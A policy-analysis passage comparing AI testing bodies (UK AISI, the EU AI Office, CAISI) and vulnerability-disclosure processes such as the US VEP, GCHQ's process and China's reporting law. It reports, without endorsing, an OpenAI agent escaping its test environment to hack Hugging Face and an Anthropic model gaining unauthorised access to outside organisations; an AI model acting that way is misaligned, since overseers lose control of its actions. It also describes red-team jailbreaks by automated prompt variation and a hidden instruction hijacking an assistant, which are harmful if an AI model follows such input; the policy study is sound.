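CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, test closed models only when the developers agree. UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and a long public record of breaking models' safeguards, but it lost early access to American models for 17 days in autumn 2026 because the White House asked developers to withhold them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has had the legal power to require developers to give it access to their models since August 2, 2026, but its technical staff is small and there is no public sign that it has used that power.

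### Britain's testing institute

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023 and runs it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Other researchers also use those facilities, so the £1.5 billion doesn't show how much computing the institute gets. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

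*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's regular annual funding is nearly nine times that. The institute can pay salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the civil service but low for the AI industry, and it has hired people from OpenAI, Google and the intelligence agencies. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

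The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending their networks and helps them after serious attacks, while the institute measures what AI models could do to those networks. When the institute published its results on Mythos, it referred readers to the NCSC for advice on protecting themselves. In September 2025 the two published a joint post on applying the software industry's disclosure practices to bypasses of AI safeguards.

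The institute is a civilian evaluator with ties to the security agencies. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the spring of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the institute shares some unpublished work with national security agencies. By November it had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A tester who gives the institute a serious jailbreak should probably assume that GCHQ may learn of it.

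### Checking Anthropic's claim about Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for a public release. The warning was also good advertising, so outsiders had reason to want someone else to check it. According to *That Mythos moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification, and the UK AI Security Institute could provide a like-for-like comparison because it had tested models' cyber skills since 2023. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

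The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute averaged each model's results over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (fragments of text) each.

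The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model carries out a full attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to take over, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. On the other range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network, so the attempt showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

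The model finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 is only weak evidence of improvement, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version's completion of "Cooling Tower" strengthens the case for improvement.

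The institute acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, took this to mean that the question was still open. That is fair for Anthropic's broad claim, but the tests supported the narrower claim that Mythos was a real advance on earlier models.

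The ranges also did not test the ability that had alarmed people most, finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The institute listed vulnerability discovery on real systems as future work. Although it was skilled, worked quickly and had the developer's help, it settled only part of the dispute because its existing tests did not cover the rest.

In the evaluation, Mythos Preview kept improving on the ranges up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and in July the institute warned that lower-budget tests may understate what a model can do (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). Measuring the capability gain from a jailbreak by comparing the jailbroken model with a weaker one therefore requires a stated token budget as well as a stated number of tries.

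### Breaking safeguards, developer by developer

The institute's red team, led by Xander Davies, attacks the safeguards of all the leading developers. In a session the Times watched in May 2026, four testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated variations of the request until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The team had also recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

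The main measure in this work is how long experts need to get past a model's defences. By Davies's figures, that time rose roughly fortyfold within six months for some models. It is useful for tracking how much a developer's defences have improved, but it depends on the attackers and their tools, and a new automated attack could suddenly reduce it. It also doesn't measure how much harm the resulting answers could do.

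When developers cooperate, the institute gets very good access. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the institute's testers models trained without the usual refusals, its internal policy guidance, and test setups with some safeguards switched off. An adjudicator would need these things to judge capability gain and breach. But according to the Times, the institute doesn't receive information about how developers train their models.

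The red team gives its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. This suits both sides as long as they agree, but the institute has no regulatory power, so a developer who thinks a finding is wrong or trivial can release the model anyway. It is unclear whether developers see the institute's public reports in draft, or what happens to the text if they object. Outside testers have no formal role in the process.

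The institute publishes methods, software and many results, and its testing tool, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. It also keeps a lot of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. Its published safeguard results often leave out names. In May 2024, for example, it reported on five models identified only by colours. Unlike withholding a working jailbreak, which protects the public, leaving out the developer's name mostly protects the developer, and it prevents anyone from using the result in a dispute about a particular product.

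The AI Security Institute has published a measurement that would be useful in such a dispute. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the gap stays near its current size, jailbreaking a new closed model will offer little extra capability after about half a year, because anyone will be able to download an open model that is as good.

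### Seventeen days without new models

The weakness of testing by agreement became obvious in September 2026, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, citing Politico). A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". The aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The request became public just after both companies launched new models on September 22, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time within a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

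By October 11 the administration had reversed itself, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They note that a power to compel access would need legislation. Even a British law might not have helped much here, since Anthropic could have offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, as it did.

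The institute could still have attacked any publicly sold model as an ordinary customer, with the same limits GAO faced. In a dispute like the one over Fable 5, which the institute had tested before release, the government asking developers to withhold the model could also have taken a position on the jailbreak.

### The EU procedure, from alert to court

European law gives the AI Office powers that the British institute lacks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from what such models can do. The Office is responsible for checking that they do, and a serious jailbreak could come before it.

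1. **Alert.** A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, whom the Commission selects, can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Office may also act without one.
2. **Dialogue and documents.** The Office can hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its tests and safeguards. The Commission can also formally request documents and information.
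3. **Evaluation.** After consulting a board of member-state representatives, the Office can test the model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
4. **Measures.** The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. It can also make a developer's own promises legally binding.
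5. **Fine.** The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and considers the reply. It can then impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine.
6. **Court.** The developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The power to evaluate comes from Article 92 of the Act. The current version, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the Commission demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also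 order the developer to switch off logging of the tests, so the developer can't watch the evaluators work and quietly block the attack.

These rules would meet most of an adjudicator's needs in a jailbreak dispute, but they have two gaps. The Act refers to access to the "model", and a classifier is a separate program, so a developer might argue that it isn't covered. The references to hosting infrastructure and employee access probably cover classifiers too. The more serious gap is that the regulation does not require developers to keep old classifiers, so the disputed version could be gone before the evaluators arrive.

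A developer facing preliminary findings that may lead to a fine has at least 21 days to respond, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It also gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file on the developer's behalf, provided they don't pass it on, even to the developer. This is a practical way to let someone challenge secret evidence, and it would suit jailbreak cases, where neither side should publish the prompts and outputs.

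The person who found the jailbreak has almost none of these rights. A "downstream provider" (a company that builds products on someone else's model) can lodge a complaint and comment before the Commission closes the resulting case. Amazon might have qualified in June, since it uses Claude in its own products. An academic or nonprofit tester would have to persuade the scientific panel or the Office to take an interest, and would have no right to see the developer's answer.

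A case can also end without a finding on the disputed facts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the binding promises to a procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers remedies and the Commission drops the case without establishing an infringement. A developer could promise a stronger classifier while maintaining that the jailbreak was trivial. That might well be the best result for safety, but the public would not learn who was right.

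EU courts examine fines thoroughly, but when they review the Commission's other decisions, they usually give it some latitude on complex technical questions and look for obvious errors. A court would be good at deciding whether the Commission had ignored the developer's evidence, but much less likely to reopen the question of how many attempts a fair test requires.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

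All of these powers apply as of December 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not postpone the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The implementing regulation has been in force since August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

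The Office moved quickly to the second step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients.

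In October Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, connects the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office had found them insufficient.

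Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model in internal testing may fall outside it. That objection would not apply to a jailbreak of a product on sale in Europe.

All publicly known uses of the new powers are requests for information. Nothing public indicates that the Office has evaluated a model under Article 92 or that the Commission has fined anyone. On September 11, a Commission spokesman mentioned the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the Commission describes informal technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where those fail.

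### Who would run the tests in Brussels

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including technologists, lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. It did not say how many of them could attack a model. The whole Office is about as large as the British institute's technical staff, and it also has to supervise a law, promote European AI and handle copyright complaints.

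Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as "thinner still". In a report he cites, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. To get some of the missing expertise, the Commission invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating models, including their ability to assist cyberattacks.

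The rules on independence make the shortage worse. When the Commission appoints an expert, it has to consider any contract the expert has had with the developer, or another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but many of the people who know how to break a modern classifier learned by working for the companies that build them. The Commission could still appoint someone with a declared connection, since it only has to consider such contracts, but the developer can object to the choice.

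UK AISI would be an obvious candidate to do the testing for the Office. Its arrangements with developers, such as a research agreement with Google DeepMind, might then count against it, even though it gained much of its experience through them. The British government might also hesitate to let its institute collect evidence for a European fine, since developers could respond by withdrawing the access they now give voluntarily.

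### The two bodies compared

| Criterion | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Proven in cyber tests and safeguard attacks | Little public evidence; likely to need outside experts |
| Access | Deep if the developer agrees; otherwise only the public product | A legal right to employee-level access, with no known use so far |
| Independence | No power over developers and a need for their goodwill | Less need for goodwill, but the Commission investigates, decides and promotes European AI |
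| Openness | Publishes methods and many results; keeps others private | Must protect business secrets; the regulation doesn't require it to publish evaluations |
| Fair procedure | No formal rights for either side | Detailed rights for developers, few for testers |
| Correction of mistakes | Can retest a model; no formal appeal | Can reopen a closed case; EU courts can review decisions |

UK AISI's independence is the hardest entry to judge. Its leaders have taken conflicts of interest seriously, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. But the government wants investment and favors from the companies whose models the institute tests. The Treasury's October announcement included up to £200 million of model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and there is no evidence that the credits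 have affected a test. Still, a minister who has just accepted them would have a reason to avoid publishing a damaging report about either company.

The Commission would have less reason than the US Commerce Department to protect an American developer, but the developer would probably accuse it of favoring European rivals. Reasoned decisions and court review partly address that charge, because they let the developer challenge the Commission's evidence instead of its motives.

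The two bodies differ even more clearly in speed. The British institute published its Mythos results within six days. A developer gets 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, longer than the 18 days that the US export controls on Fable 5 lasted in June. The Commission can order interim measures sooner, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of an infringement. It would then restrict a model before a full test, as Commerce did, but it would have to give legal grounds that a court could examine.

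### The British proposal for independent checks

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. One is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". The others concern human control, openness about risks and incidents, and public confidence that AI does good. UK AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

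Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a natural role here for the institute as an "honest broker", because it belongs to neither AI superpower. But an honest broker needs to see the models, which belong to American companies, and the US government interrupted the sharing in September.

The proposal doesn't yet specify who would count as an independent tester, what developers would have to show them, or who would settle the dispute if a developer rejected their findings. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered to evaluate their models, which leaves the companies to decide whether to cooperate. An agreement could improve on this without creating an international regulator. If the United States promised not to block foreign testers, and developers agreed to preserve the disputed version of a model and its classifiers, UK AISI could at least examine a contested jailbreak without first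 negotiating for the evidence.

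## The Vulnerabilities Equities Process and the NSA's two roles

The NSA, which the June 2026 order put in charge of measuring AI models' cyber capabilities, has two conflicting jobs. It protects the government's most sensitive networks and breaks into foreign ones, and both may run the same version of Windows. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw, the patch protects Russian computers as well as American ones. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it can go on reading Russian files, but anyone else who finds the flaw can read American ones.

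Officials call these competing interests "equities". The US government weighs them through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which decides whether to disclose a zero-day or keep it for intelligence use. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched.

### One flaw's route through the process

The White House published the charter for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process on November 15, 2017, with a statement reprinted in *Document* (Sauter, 2017). Suppose that an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular router. The charter covers flaws that are "newly discovered and not publicly known", so the NSA has to submit this one to the executive secretariat, which is also at the NSA, and recommend either disclosing it or keeping it secret.

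The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* (Zetter Zero Day) that the secretariat then has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five to reply. Under the charter, if any of them objects to the recommendation, the agencies' experts get seven more business days to reach an agreement. Cases they can't settle go to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month and votes if it can't reach consensus. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the NSA has another seven business days to tell the manufacturer. That makes 20 business days, or four weeks, not counting the wait for a board meeting.

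An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, the president's security staff, which has run the process since 2017. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or a foreign adversary are exploiting the flaw. The board can also compromise by telling only selected organisations, limiting how agencies may use the flaw, or alerting the vendor by unspecified "indirect means".

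Ten bodies sit on the board: the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. Defense's delegation includes the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. NIST and CAISI are part of Commerce. Software companies and the public have no seat.

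The charter lists questions for the board under four headings. The defensive questions cover how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The intelligence questions cover what the flaw could be used for and whether the agencies could get the same information another way. The other two headings cover relations with industry and with foreign partners. The charter sets no weights for the questions, so two boards could give the same answers and still vote differently.

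Agencies don't have to submit a flaw to the board if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared it on similar terms, but they must report each exclusion to the board's chair. Zetter points out that sellers need a non-disclosure agreement when they want to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers flaws that other buyers may already be using, which are the ones the public would most want patched.

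An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning what it is. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

### Heartbleed and EternalBlue

The government wrote the first version of the process in 2010 and kept it secret. That version put the secretariat in the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, the agency's defensive arm, according to the privacy group EPIC. For the next three years, agencies mostly ignored the procedure. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA reviewed the vulnerabilities it found internally but didn't bring them to the National Security Council. In December 2013, a review group that Obama had appointed after Edward Snowden's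 leaks recommended disclosing zero-days unless there was a clear national security need to keep them secret.

The public learned about the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that many websites use to encrypt traffic. A computer could send a website a short message, state that the message was much longer, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2014, two years after a programmer had introduced it by mistake. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for most of that time. ODNI denied this and, to support its denial, revealed the process, which it described as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". No public evidence has settled who was right.

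To believe the denial, the public had to trust a procedure that agencies had barely followed during most of the period in question. But disbelieving a denial can also be a mistake. An intelligence agency that truly didn't know about a flaw can't easily prove it, since the proof would be in secret files. Any NSA statement about a disputed jailbreak would have the same problem.

EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows network file sharing, is a much clearer case of harm. According to the Washington Post, the agency used it for more than five years, and officials discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. They told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

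On May 12, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself and locked their files for ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. NotPetya, a more destructive attack, used the same tool in June. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, the two attacks caused ten billion dollars in damage.

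Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the November charter as a response to growing demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers' leaks. A better procedure might not have prevented WannaCry. The victims had two months to install the patch, and many would presumably have been just as slow if the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012. But five more years would have given most of them time to replace the vulnerable machines.

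### Thirty-nine disclosures

In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its review and were in products made or used in the United States. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many flaws there were. Trivial flaws also count the same as serious ones like the one EternalBlue exploited, so an agency could disclose 91% and keep nearly all the useful ones.

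Congress has required a public annual count since 2020. Senator Ron Wyden published the first in January 2025, a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence titled *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, 29 of them on first review. It had reviewed the other ten in earlier years and kept them secret. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws that vendors then patched, but the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. The 2023 report was still the only one available when Zetter wrote about it.

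The page doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept. If the 29 made up 90% of the flaws reviewed for the first time, the board kept about three new ones that year. At that rate, the ten older flaws it released would have taken more than three years to accumulate. Either the board released unusually many old flaws in 2023, or it keeps a larger share than officials suggest. The classified version of the report goes to the congressional intelligence committees and should include the number submitted, but Wyden's office told Zetter that even this doesn't allow proper oversight. A Wyden aide added that the public doesn't know, for example, how often offensive agencies outvote defensive ones.

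How long a flaw stays secret matters as well. A 2017 study by the research institute RAND examined about 200 zero-days from a private seller and found that they typically survived for nearly seven years. It estimated that outsiders would find 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, working with flaws in browsers and phones, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. If a fraction r of flaws is rediscovered each year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within seven years is

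1 − (1 − r)^7,

which is about 34% at RAND's rate and 68% at 15% a year. RAND's sample is probably closer to what the NSA holds, because professional attackers had selected those flaws for being hard to find. But even its lower rate means that keeping a flaw for seven years gives someone else roughly a one-in-three chance of discovering it.

### The arguments for and against keeping flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, argued that some flaws let the government reach "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Some targets are so careful that a zero-day may be the only way into their computers. If the United States disclosed every flaw, it would also lose a capability that its rivals would keep. DeSombre Bernsen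 (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, treats zero-days as a strategic resource and asks whether the US government can acquire enough of them to compete with China.

The NSA also sometimes favours disclosure. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, write that some flaws were so dangerous that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell vendors about them. Because the NSA attacks computers itself, it is well placed to recognise such flaws, and taking it out of the process would remove the people who best understand what an attacker could do.

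Critics accept that some secrecy is necessary but doubt that this board can judge the risk. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, used to work at Microsoft. She told Zetter that even Microsoft found it hard to estimate the danger from a flaw, because other companies build Microsoft's code into medical devices and bank machines without telling it. She didn't see how the government could do better.

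The process also depends heavily on who is president, because only the reporting requirement is law and an administration can change the rest. Healey expected the second Trump administration, which had promised more hacking operations, to consider reversing the default so that agencies would keep a flaw secret unless someone gave a reason to disclose it. A 2017 bill would have put most of the process into law and made the Homeland Security secretary chair of the board, but it failed.

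Obama's review group recommended making the NSA's defensive directorate a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its attackers and defenders in 2016. It created a new Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019, but this too reports to the NSA's director, who also runs Cyber Command. So when the secretariat circulates a flaw that NSA hackers want to keep, its staff and the hackers both ultimately report to the same director.

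AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. Healey and Daniel argue that the process must change because AI will soon discover many more vulnerabilities. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos, and if it finds a flaw with the model, another organisation using the same model to search the same code may well find it too. The old rediscovery rates came from human researchers, whose methods varied more. A board that meets once a month would also struggle with a large volume of new flaws, as would vendors. According to a War on the Rocks commentary, vendors had by then patched fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, criticises the June 2026 order for not explaining how defenders will learn of such flaws, though the order does direct the new AI clearinghouse to coordinate patches.

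### A decision about disclosure

The VEP does not include a check on whether a flaw is real. The agency that submits a flaw has usually already confirmed that it can be exploited, so board members are unlikely to dispute that it exists. They debate how dangerous or useful it is. The vendor, who might object that the flaw is imaginary or harmless, learns about it only if the board votes to disclose it. The process therefore has no procedure for repeating a test or comparing a tester's evidence with a developer's.

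A disputed jailbreak would not normally enter the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, because the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, and a developer who disputes a report is already aware of the flaw. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was therefore outside the process as soon as Amazon told Anthropic about it.

The government hasn't said publicly whether the VEP applies to a flaw that its own staff find in an AI model. An ordinary bug in the software that runs the model clearly qualifies. For jailbreaks, the charter's text supports either answer. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit, which could include a classifier that fails to block a dangerous request. But it excludes the misuse of a device's available features to make it operate in a non-standard way, which could include jailbreaks because they are entered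 through the chatbot's ordinary text box.

Developers don't agree among themselves either. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that they generally accept reports about unauthorised access to data or theft of a model, but often exclude jailbreaks. Of the 264 vendors it classified, 103 had restrictive policies, 115 were silent about AI flaws, and 46 clarified what they would accept.

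Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, explain why machine-learning flaws fit badly into procedures like the VEP, which expect a vendor to release a patch. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and there may be no faulty line to correct. For example, small changes to a picture can fool image classifiers. The winning entry in a competition to fix this reduced accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attacks still worked more than half the time. The government has less reason to disclose a flaw if it thinks there is no fix. Lohn and Hoffman recommend telling users as well as vendors about flaws, so that users can protect themselves.

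Some of this is out of date, since Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique in under three weeks without retraining Fable 5. The trade-off Lohn and Hoffman describe still applied, because the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often. Earlier papers had also called for existing procedures to cover AI. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* argued that applying cybersecurity's disclosure policies to AI would make organisations more aware of the risks, and the workshop behind CSET's *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* recommended experimenting with extending them to AI.

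The NSA's incentive to keep an AI flaw secret depends on the kind of flaw. The agency may not need a jailbreak if it can use Mythos with fewer safeguards, but hijacking an AI agent gives an attacker access to someone else's files, as EternalBlue did. For example, a hidden instruction can make an AI assistant forward its owner's email. An equities process for AI would need to cover hijacking first, because an intelligence agency would gain most from keeping those flaws secret.

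### Britain's process and its outside inspector

Britain faces the same conflict because GCHQ attacks foreign networks, while the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, defends British ones. GCHQ published its equities process in November 2018 and acknowledged that it sometimes keeps flaws secret. A technical panel considers each flaw first. Difficult cases go to a GCHQ board, and then to an oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive. SecurityWeek notes that the chief executive, who was also a director of GCHQ, could take exceptional cases to GCHQ's head and then to the Foreign Secretary. Within twelve months of deciding to keep a flaw secret, GCHQ reviews the decision, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

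Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director at the time, defended this arrangement in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*. He argued that if the centre left GCHQ, the intelligence agencies would keep looking for flaws, but his staff would be much less likely to see them or influence the decision. This is the best argument for keeping attackers and defenders together, and it applies to the NSA too. But it depends on the defenders being able to win sometimes, and outsiders can't see how often they do. *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, objected that almost everyone making the decisions seemed to come from the intelligence community.

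Britain has one protection that the VEP lacks. An outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, checks how GCHQ uses its equities process. *The Equities Process*, published by the commissioner's office (IPCO), explains that this oversight began at the request of GCHQ's director and later gained a basis in law. The inspectors can read the secret files, and they have published criticism. In its 2019 annual report, IPCO found that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but it questioned whether GCHQ was assessing their combined risk over time and wanted better oversight by ministers.

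A panel that looks at one flaw at a time can easily miss the combined risk. If each secret flaw has a 2% chance of leaking or being found by an enemy in a given year, a panel could reasonably accept that risk for each one. But with fifty such flaws, the chance that at least one leaks or is found that year is 64%, assuming the risks are independent. One theft can also expose many flaws at once, as the Shadow Brokers' did.

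The commissioner's inspections, like any GAO could do in the United States, check whether officials followed a sound procedure but don't reproduce the flaws. Britain's process might also exclude many AI flaws. Lohn and Hoffman point out that flaws in software that is "vulnerable by design" aren't disclosed, on the grounds that fixing one hole in such software brings no security benefit. GCHQ could argue that every current language model is vulnerable by design.

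### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 1, 2021, Chinese law has required companies that make network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. It also restricts researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch exists and from passing unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer. The law gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws that private companies find, whereas the US government uses the VEP to decide what to do with flaws it finds or receives.

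A few months later, an Alibaba engineer discovered Log4Shell, the logging flaw, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

Evidence that Chinese intelligence benefits from such reports predates the rule. China's national vulnerability database belongs to a body under the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the database usually published flaws faster than the US one, after 13 days on average compared with 33, but was often much slower for flaws that attackers could use to serious effect. It took more than seven weeks to publish one flaw in Microsoft Office, while a hacking group that researchers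 linked to China was exploiting it. When Recorded Future checked again in 2018, the database had changed the publication dates of 267 of 268 unusually late entries, which hid the delays.

It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for changing nearly all the dates, though a delay alone might have one, such as an analyst taking longer over a complicated flaw. But the study couldn't show what intelligence officers did with any particular report. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the new rule might be helping the Chinese government stockpile flaws. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported in 2023 that the industry ministry shared its reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security.

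The Chinese example is a reason to be careful about mandatory reporting of jailbreaks. A law requiring testers to send every serious jailbreak to the government would give an adjudicator of disputes plenty of cases. But if the reports went to a security agency, some testers would stop looking for jailbreaks, and others would wonder who else was reading their reports.

### The algorithm with a hidden relation

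The NSA's two roles have also affected NIST, the civilian standards institute that now houses CAISI. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Computers use such numbers to make secret encryption keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One of the four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was about a thousand times slower than the alternatives.

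The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding together that many copies of the point. A computer can do this quickly even for enormous numbers, but there is no known way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result in a feasible amount of time.

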